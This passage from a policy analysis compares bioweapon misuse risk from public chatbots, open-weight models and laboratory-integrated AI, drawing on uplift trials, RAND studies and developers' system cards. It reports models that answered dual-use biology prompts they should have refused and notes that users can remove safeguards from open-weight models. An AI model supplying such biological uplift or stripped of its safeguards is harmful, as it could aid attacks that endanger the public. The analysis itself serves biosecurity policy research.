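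One developer's restrictions do little to stop a person who can use a less careful popular model from another developer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 biological research prompts and found strict refusal rates from 0.1 percent to 94.6 percent. Many of the prompts were legitimate, so a low rate is not necessarily a fault. But three models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 prompts that any model should have refused. Inglesby argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because the companies that spend time and money on safety can't make the others do so.

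### The New York Times investigation

The best-known evidence of what unvetted users might get from a chatbot came out in April 2026. Scientists who test AI products for dangerous behaviour gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots answered questions about biological attacks in ways that alarmed the scientists. Several had worked for the AI companies, including David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the American government on biological threats. He said the chatbot he tested had volunteered answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. He wants the industry to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

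The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's exchanges with an earlier Gemini model harmless and based on public information, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. OpenAI said one example would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm." Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text and giving someone what they'd need to act." She added that Anthropic had deliberately set its models to refuse too many biological questions rather than too few.

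The companies that gave these replies have products to defend, but they identify a real gap in the evidence. An expert's alarm is a poor measure of how much a novice would gain, because a novice may not be able to recognise a good answer or know what to ask next, as an expert can. No one compared the answers with what the same person could have found by searching. Relman's example also came from a product that had not yet been released. Its developer added some safeguards after his tests, though he thought them insufficient.

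The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and not all of their reactions support the view that novices are the main worry. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the suggestions creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all, but was concerned about experienced people using AI.

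The investigation also reports a real-world case. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had asked for information already available online. If the accusation is true, the case shows that would-be attackers do turn to public chatbots, but not that the chatbot helped him more than a library would have.

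### Open-weight models

A company that hosts its own model can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of these things once it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use such a model without an account and without anyone else knowing what they ask it. If unvetted access is the main danger, open-weight models are the most extreme case of it.

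In 2026, Guerra and colleagues at RAND evaluated several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Guerra told RAND in an interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models," meaning the most advanced ones. Her team also found that users can remove the models' safeguards.

Other tests suggest how close "comparable" might be. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The closed models from then are now well behind the frontier, so a more recent comparison is more useful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught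 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). The newsletter warns that this estimate relies on a generous definition of catching up, so the true lag may be longer. The estimate also covers AI capabilities in general, and the lag in biology may differ. But the gap did not obviously widen over the summer. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios'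 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

This is a serious problem for gating. If open-weight models stay four months behind, a capability that developers withhold from the public today will be available for download in about four months, so restricting hosted models only delays access. The same delay applies to each new capability, so unvetted users would always be some months behind vetted ones. How useful this delay is depends on what others do with the time. Four months might be long enough to warn DNA suppliers about a specific new danger, but it is far too short to build new defences from nothing, since RAND (2026) says that some of the safeguards in its proposed strategy will take years to build and test.

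Restricting access to hosted models could make some misuse harder to see. Anthropic could investigate its five cases because the requests passed through its systems. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen the requests. A suspicious user driven to such a model by a restriction may get a slightly worse assistant, but the hosted model's developer loses any warning the user's questions would have given.

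One could try to close the gap by also controlling open-weight releases. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world that had only well-guarded closed models of that ability. This estimate is a personal judgment, not the output of a model that others could check. It probably reflects a small chance of an enormous catastrophe rather than a steady number of deaths each year. The essay also credits open-weight models with speeding up AI safety research, which may reduce larger risks later.

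In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei accepts that open-weight models may be riskier because developers cannot monitor or recall them. He opposes a ban, although his company sells closed models and would gain from weaker open competition. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would do nothing to prevent biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would work only if they were global and included China.

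Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter that month urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Amodei agrees with them that openness helps competition, but he doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a biological attacker with a capable model might work quickly with widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. This is a forecast about future models, and he says tests should settle such questions.

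Few developers run the tests that would settle these questions. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards they propose for evaluating such models, and most met none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test that measures how much a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies. This test can miss a large total increase in risk across a series of releases, because each new model adds very little once several similar ones are available. Since nobody can take a release back, a mistake early in the series also becomes part of the baseline for judging every later release.

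### Information without a laboratory

The main objection to this argument is that people with wide access to information still may not have a laboratory. Guerra, who takes the risks of open-weight models seriously, told RAND that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker must then obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Palacios made a similar point to The New York Times, comparing viruses to the finest clocks and asking whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together.

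The objection is strong against the simplest version of the argument, in which every chatbot user counts as a potential attacker. Most users could not make progress toward an attack, and trials with novices have so far found that chatbots teach some laboratory skills but give limited help with the full range of work. In the earlier calculation, this would make the ordinary user's chance of success tiny, perhaps small enough to offset the larger number of users.

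That objection is weaker when the argument concentrates on people between complete beginners and experts. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach its "High" level of biological risk, which it defined as meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training" (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). People who have taken a few laboratory courses have skills that complete beginners lack, and they far outnumber specialists in dangerous viruses. Some also have access to equipment through a university or a job. Others could pay outside laboratories for some of the work, as Mithril Medicine's founder did, and The New York Times notes that companies sell synthetic DNA to consumers online.

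If open-weight models eventually give everyone much the same information, however, the objection becomes more important. Vetted scientists could then learn little more from their AI system than the public could from open models, and their remaining advantage would be their laboratories. It would become less important to restrict access to a model and more important to control who can get materials and use the machines.

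## The case that the answer depends on who is misusing the system

People who worry most about laboratories tend to have a trained scientist in mind, while people who worry most about chatbots picture an amateur working alone. Both could be right about the attacker they have in mind. The third position is therefore that which kind of access is riskier depends on the attacker, and that anyone who ranks the two should first say whose misuse they mean. Chan and colleagues likewise call the level of risk "a function of context." None of the works below applies this idea directly to laboratories and chatbots, so the comparison combines several of them.

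### Novices and experts

Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is an early source for the split between novices and experts. Batalis based it on the AI tools of autumn 2023. She compares scientifically naive users with scientifically knowledgeable ones, and chatbots with biological AI tools. She asks what each kind of user could do without AI, and then what each kind of tool would change.

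A naive user has little or no scientific training and is more likely to attempt a known pathogen or toxin than a new one. A chatbot could help this person gather information, because it explains things in plain language and doesn't require them to know the right terms. Batalis thought it unclear whether this was much better than an internet search, and the person would still need practical skill. A knowledgeable user doesn't need the explanations. A chatbot might help them find papers faster, but it would not fundamentally change what they can do. Biological AI tools could matter more to this user, by helping them design something new or more dangerous and by reducing the number of designs to test. In 2023, naive users could rarely use such tools because they didn't know enough biology or programming.

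This fits the comparison between chatbots and laboratories only roughly, since people can run many biological AI tools at home. It also fits less well than it did in 2023. Batalis expected beginners to gain more from these tools once a chatbot could choose the tool, run it, explain the results, and either write out the laboratory steps or control the equipment. RAND's tests of tool use found that agents can now do some of the computer work, and novices can use agents. But a novice would still need laboratory equipment for an agent to control. AI has probably done more to close the gap between novices and experts in computer work than in laboratory work.

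Batalis's main advice is to decide which attacker a policy is for before writing it. Her example is a safety rule attached to federal research funding. The rule may prevent accidents in funded laboratories, but it would do little about a lone attacker, who is unlikely to apply for a grant. Another CSET report also separates deliberate attacks from accidents in legitimate research, and matches policy options to the planning and physical stages of each.

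### Individuals, groups and states

A RAND analysis published in August 2026 considers attackers' resources and what might deter them, as well as their expertise. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers assessed what each type of attacker could do at each step, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where safeguards could hinder them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that they used six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's.

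RAND concludes that safeguards that cut off information or materials may stop a lone individual with few resources or little expertise. States and other well-resourced groups "might be immune to access controls," so it recommends deterring them by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught. ScholarPeer describes ideologically driven groups as fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, and state programmes as hard to block but easier to deter.

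For a lone novice, then, the controls on public chatbots matter a good deal, but what a distant laboratory connects to its AI system hardly matters unless the novice can get into that system. For a state, neither kind of access may matter much, because it has its own scientists and laboratories and can run an open-weight model in private. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), lead author Steph Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state programme.

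An insider fits neither of these two cases well. A scientist acting alone may have no more money than any other individual, but cutting off supplies does little to stop someone who already has them. Deterrence might work better on an insider than on an anonymous chatbot user, because an insider has a career to lose and is known to colleagues. It would not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

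Actors also differ in their willingness to attack, not only in their ability. CNAS (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, judged states unlikely to carry out large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It said terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone attackers had tried repeatedly, with limited success. A reading list from CGSR (2026), the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises a 2025 paper by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new state weapons programmes. If these assessments are right, the actors most able to succeed are among the least likely to try, and AI would change the risk most by helping people who already want to attack but can't.

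Deterrence only works if an attacker expects others to find out who did it. According to a CGSR workshop summary (2026), most specialists expect any use of biological weapons to be covert, which makes timely detection and attribution central. RAND also wants detection because determined attackers can get around restrictions. One attacker might question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from separate vendors. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone who combined their information would see a pattern. The same is true of someone who uses both a chatbot and a laboratory, so sharing warning signs, one of the nine measures in RAND's strategy, could help there too.

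### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how easily the ranking can change. Let the added risk be the expected number of extra successful attacks, which is the number of malicious users multiplied by the increase in each one's chance of success.

Suppose ten malicious people use a public chatbot, which raises each one's chance of success from 0.01 percent to 0.05 percent. That is a rise of 0.04 percentage points, or 0.0004, so the added risk is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004. Suppose also that one malicious person works in a laboratory with an integrated AI system, which raises their chance from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The added risk in the laboratory is 1 × 0.005 = 0.005, slightly more than the added risk from the chatbot.

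Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Added risk, public chatbot | Added risk, laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| AI helps the laboratory user half as much | 0.004 | 0.0025 |
| One impostor gets through vetting | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Both changes together | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Halving the laboratory uplift makes the chatbot the greater risk. Letting in one impostor makes laboratories two and a half times as risky as the chatbot. Making both changes gives the original result. The impostor in the table has an insider's skills and access to a laboratory. Someone who tricked a developer into giving them a more permissive model, but had no laboratory, would add less risk.

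The ranking depends on two ratios. In the starting case, each malicious laboratory user gains 12.5 times as much as each malicious chatbot user, and there are a tenth as many malicious laboratory users. The product of these ratios is 1.25, and any result above 1 means that laboratories add more risk. The earlier calculation, which found that ordinary chatbot users added more, assumed that attackers were equally rare among scientists and the public. That left one malicious scientist for every thousand malicious chatbot users, compared with one for every ten here. This difference alone is enough to reverse the ranking, and nobody has good data on the real proportion.

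The formula also counts every successful attack as equally bad. If Batalis is right, a novice would probably attempt something already known, so an expert might cause far more harm. If a successful attack from a laboratory killed three times as many people on average, laboratories would be the greater risk even after their uplift was halved (0.0025 × 3 = 0.0075, against 0.004).

How much severity matters depends on which attacks one counts. RAND's report covers only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which Guerra says in a RAND (2026) podcast caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Her historical comparisons include the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. A toxin attack that killed a hundred people would fall far below the report's threshold. A police force worried about local poisonings and a government worried about pandemics could therefore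 agree on every number and still rank the two kinds of access differently.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula does not account for detection. If laboratories caught half of all insiders before they could do any harm, while nobody caught the chatbot users, the laboratory figure would fall from 0.005 to 0.0025, the same drop as halving the uplift would cause.

It also treats the number of attackers as fixed, although AI and the controls on it could change that number. Deterrence would lower it, but Batalis points out that the belief that chatbots make biological weapons easier to build could attract people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach. If the chatbot in the example drew in two more attackers, each with a 0.05 percent chance of success, they would add 0.001 and bring the chatbot level with the laboratories. This could happen even if the chatbot's answers were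 no better than a library's, as long as people believed they were better.

The calculation also omits defensive benefits. CGSR's workshop summary says AI can help detect attacks, trace who was responsible and quickly produce treatments. Laboratories would do much of that work, so a restriction that reduced misuse by scientists could also slow the response to an outbreak, natural or deliberate. A fuller calculation would subtract the harm each kind of access helps prevent, which may be even harder to estimate than the harm it causes.

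Finally, the formula does not count harm that an agent starts by itself, so it gives zero whenever there are no malicious users. Because physical accidents of this kind require an agent connected to equipment, leaving them out makes laboratories look safer than they are.

### Whether anyone can estimate the numbers

The answer "it depends" is useful to a policymaker only if someone can estimate the factors it depends on. Otherwise each side can choose numbers that support its existing view, and the third position becomes a way to avoid deciding.

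The objection has a lot of force at present. Nobody can test a whole attack, so researchers rely on what Guerra calls snapshots of parts of the process, and some of those snapshots are missing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that considers what a model can do, who might misuse it, and under what conditions. It reports experts' hypotheses that some capabilities would help novices as well as skilled people, while others would mainly help groups and skilled individuals. But it left out autonomous biological research and the linking of language models to biological tools, because no standard tests for them existed. Those are the capabilities closest to laboratory integration, so the risk from laboratory systems was harder to assess. RAND's later tests of agents with biological tools only begin to fill this gap.

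One reply is that rough numbers are better than none. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that a quantitative estimate can show how uncertain the overall answer is and which premises experts disagree about. In the worked example, two people who disagreed about the ranking could at least find out whether they disagreed about the number of insiders or about how much AI helps them. GovAI limits its analysis to individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and says misuse by states needs separate study, as the third position would recommend.

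Experts' judgments can supply some of the missing numbers. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) had experts judge the maturity of eight technologies, then used the answers to assess how far each might lower barriers for nonstate attackers. Other researchers can repeat the survey to see what has changed, which is useful because the answer can go out of date quickly. Guerra told Axios in August that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." Repeating a survey doesn't make it accurate, though, and attacks are too rare to check the experts' judgments against.

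A second reply is that some measures are worth taking under any ranking. Checks on who buys dangerous materials could stop both a novice who learnt from a chatbot and an impostor who fooled an AI developer. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the August report, says its strategy is meant to be "robust across a range of future possibilities." The reply seems right for the cheaper measures. But according to ScholarPeer, the hardest would take more than four years to build. A government that can't pay for everything at once still has to decide which attackers to deal with first.

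The most useful missing number for choosing between the two kinds of access may be how much AI adds to a trained scientist's chances, which trials with novices can't measure. Halving that number was enough to reverse the ranking.

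## Whether knowledge or laboratory work is the harder barrier

Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen has to know what to do and be able to do it. Much of the disagreement between the three positions comes from different guesses about which is harder. If most would-be attackers lack knowledge, a public chatbot could supply it to any of them, and connecting laboratories to AI adds little risk. If the hands-on work stops them, a chatbot helps them little, but a laboratory that sends an AI system's designs to robots or trained staff removes that obstacle.

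Which barrier is harder may also depend on the person, since experts can already do the bench work in their own field. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may help these experts move into neighbouring fields.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. People who think laboratory work is the harder barrier often cite it because written instructions usually leave it out.

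The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and some members with scientific training. It released what it produced in and around Tokyo several times, with no known deaths. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, killed more than a dozen people.

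Aum's failure shows that money and textbooks are not enough, but it is weaker evidence that bench skill was what the sect lacked. Its best-known anthrax release used a harmless vaccine strain, which looks like a failure of knowledge or supply that better technique alone would not have fixed. The sect was also secretive and in a hurry, so this one case can't show which problem mattered most.

Some of the difficulty comes from the term “tacit knowledge” itself. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) call it an umbrella term that can cover any know-how needed for an experiment. Some of that know-how could be written down but hasn't been, such as the instrument knowledge that Anthropic, in its hardware standard, asks laboratories to record. A video can convey some of the rest, and some takes many hours of practice. AI could help a lot with know-how that just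 needs writing down, but very little with skills that take hours of practice.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In early 2025, the evidence seemed to show that AI was removing knowledge as a barrier. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of experts in their own specialities on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions mentioned earlier. Newer models have since overtaken o3, so the test is now mainly of historical interest. It also measured only what a model knew, not whether a novice could use that knowledge in the laboratory.

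The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had internet access, and 77 had internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

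The chatbots made no detectable difference to the main result, which was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further through the tasks they didn't finish, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

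Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval).

The range is very wide. If a novice with only the internet has a 20 percent chance of completing some task, the best estimate with AI is 28 percent, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent. These results are consistent with a chatbot that lowers novices' success by wasting their time with bad advice, or with one that more than doubles it. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent, which is suggestive but well short of proof.

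AI may still have helped with the core sequence, even though the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. They had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the sequence, about three times the share that did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of completing it.

The interval does make a very large gain unlikely, at least for these users and these models. In the previous section's worked example, the chatbot multiplied a malicious user's chance of success by five. If it multiplied that chance by 2.62, its added risk would fall from 0.004 to about 0.0016, a third of the laboratory figure. An attack is not a typical laboratory task, so the new figure, like the old one, is not a forecast. Still, the trial found little gain, which counts against the assumption that chatbots had already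 transformed what novices could do in the laboratory by mid-2025.

The result surprised most specialists. A group of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to complete the core sequence. METR reports that several people revised their estimates of current risk somewhat downwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the group's forecasts of biological risk converged after its members learned the result and saw each other's answers. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently saw other barriers besides novices' lack of bench skill.

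The trial's conditions differed from those of a person at home with a chatbot. Both groups had a stocked laboratory, and Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up equipment. Their participants were more like new students in a university department than outsiders, so even the low completion rates probably overstate an outsider's chances. However, a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

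### Why the chatbots helped so little

Some of what participants reported supports the view that a lack of hands-on skill was the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

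But the tasks people failed don't fit that explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which requires choosing the right pieces and ingredients. The models often gave wrong answers about this task. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. For DNA assembly, at least, part of the barrier was knowledge the chatbots of the time lacked.

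*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, points to the same conclusion. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If these findings are right, the trial's result could go out of date quickly, because better advice would remove one of the reasons participants failed, even if novices' laboratory skills stayed the same.

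Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, go further and argue that relying on a lack of laboratory experience is a poor security strategy, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The cell-growing result gives this some support, but the core sequence gives it much less, since over 90 percent of both groups failed to complete it even with a full laboratory and eight weeks.

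More accurate advice may also help novices less than one would expect, because they still have to get it out of the model. In the trial, 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Yet heavy users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could check this. In a METR post, a senior author of the trial points out that such a trial measures the combination of a model's abilities and people's ability to use them. Many participants may have been slow to learn.

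Using the AI well may therefore be a separate barrier from knowledge and manual skill. If so, laboratory integration might lower it, because an agent that reads an instrument directly doesn't depend on a novice to notice that something looks odd, describe it properly and ask about it. It is unknown whether this would have helped the Active Site participants, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

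### Novices at a computer

When novices work only on a computer, the effect of AI is much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on coding and design problems, each with AI or without it.

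Novices were right about 5 percent of the time without AI and about 18 percent of the time with it, or about three and a half times as often. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is larger because it is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer were 1 to 19 without AI and 4.16 to 19 with it. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, implies an accuracy with AI of between 12 and 27 percent. Even the bottom of this interval is a clear improvement, whereas the interval from the wet-lab trial includes the possibility that AI made participants do worse.

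On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while virologists averaged about 22 percent. But Zhang and colleagues gave the virologists only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices ample time, so the comparison favors the novices. One of the models available to the novices, o3, had scored 43.8 percent on the same test on its own, which suggests that, as in the laboratory, users left much of the models' ability unused.

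AI did not clearly help on a long virology design problem. People with AI scored 53.4 percent and people without it scored 58.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the central scientific paper for the problem, and they think this meant participants had to read for information rather than search for it. If so, AI helps novices on other tasks partly by letting them find the right source faster.

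The study has several limitations. Participants knew whether they had AI, and some had tested language models before. The researchers could not rule out secret AI use in the group without it, although that would have made the measured gain too small. Almost 90 percent of people with AI reported no trouble with the models' safeguards, but this applies only to the safeguards in place in mid-2025. The most important limitation is that the study included no physical laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barriers of both tacit technical knowledge and specialised expertise, but their results support the claim about expertise much better than the claim about tacit knowledge. They call the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question.

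Chan and colleagues conclude from the two trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The trials used models of about the same age, which makes the contrast more convincing. But they differed in their participants, tasks and measures, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the size of the laboratory barrier.

### Agents that operate biological tools

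Both trials predate the agents that laboratories now use. In June 2026, RAND published a test by Lee and colleagues of seven agents built on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Many of the agents were right about 80 percent of the time when asked which biological tool performs a certain function. When the question described a design goal and the agent had to work out what kind of tool to use, many scores fell to between 30 and 70 percent. The most advanced closed models also refused many of the riskier questions, or a filter blocked the questions.

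In two case studies, AI agents were better at naming tools than at operating them. They usually chose a sensible approach and often succeeded, but most could not succeed every time. They tended to make mistakes in handling data or working without supervision. The best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones, though the tasks were too basic to reveal a gap between the most capable models. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably improve the results, so an expert directing such an agent may have less of an advantage over a novice than expected.

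GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents blur Batalis's division between chatbots for novices and biological tools for experts. RAND's results fit that argument for computational work, but they do not show whether it holds for laboratory work, because the study took place entirely on computers and nobody checked whether any of the designs would work.

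Better tools could lower the laboratory barrier even if no one became better at laboratory work. Today's design tools produce many candidates that fail, and someone has to make and test them to find the few that work. Lee and colleagues expect the risk to grow as tools need fewer attempts. Each failed candidate the software avoids saves an attacker an experiment, so knowledge and laboratory work are partly interchangeable.

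OpenAI has published tests closer to laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. Interpreting such data is a large part of what people mean by tacit knowledge. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that models still fall short in some areas. In an earlier project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI tested how GPT-5 proposes and refines ideas using results from a real laboratory. Both projects measure what the AI can do, without comparing people who had access to it with people who didn't.

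### Developers' judgments of newer models

Without new trials, the main public evidence about the latest models comes from their developers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It says in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that it did this because of the model's powerful capabilities. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that restrict its use for biology, so a judgment about how the underlying model could help an attacker doesn't apply to what the public can use.

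Anthropic makes these judgments using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise the team would otherwise need for new weapons. Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1. Its *System Card* (September 2026) introduces the next pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

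The CB-1 judgment can be consistent with the Active Site trial, in which AI made little difference to people with basic backgrounds. The models it covers are newer than those in the trial, and a developer may reasonably turn on safeguards before anyone has proved that they are necessary. METR recommends doing so because safeguards take months to build. A decision to treat a model as past CB-1 therefore reflects the developer's caution as well as the model's capability, and it can't replace a measurement.

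CB-2 matters more for laboratories because it is about experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists two automated CB-2 tests, both computer-based prediction or design problems. Anthropic also tested trained biologists with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally. According to one later summary, biologists with PhDs who had the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. This suggests that AI can help experts a good deal with planning, which is also where the novice trials found it most useful. The result therefore provides little evidence about what experts could achieve in a laboratory.

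Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably had not reached CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had decided this. They said Anthropic had relied too heavily on the subjective judgments of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They estimated that people taking one of the automated tests had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to assess the chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers.

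Some subjectivity is probably unavoidable, because no responsible company could test a model by having a team build a new weapon. That makes independent review more important, since outsiders can't repeat the measurement. They usually have only documents to work from. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was and did not evaluate the models.

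### The missing comparison

No trial appears to have measured how much 2026 models help people in a wet lab, or compared how experts perform in a working laboratory with and without AI. A literature search in mid-2026 found 11 trials of AI uplift in biology, and none tested experienced people at the bench.

Even those trials would not settle whether laboratory integration adds more than chat. That requires comparing the same kind of users on the same tasks, with chat alone and with an integrated laboratory. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, though the closest studies each cover a different part of it.

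| Study | Who did the work | AI system | Physical experiments | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Chatbots | Yes | Same laboratory, internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Chatbots | No | Internet only |
| Lee and colleagues | Agents alone | Agents running biological tools | No | None without AI |
| Ginkgo and OpenAI | GPT-5, staff and robots | Model connected to a cloud laboratory | Yes | Published record, not the same staff without AI |

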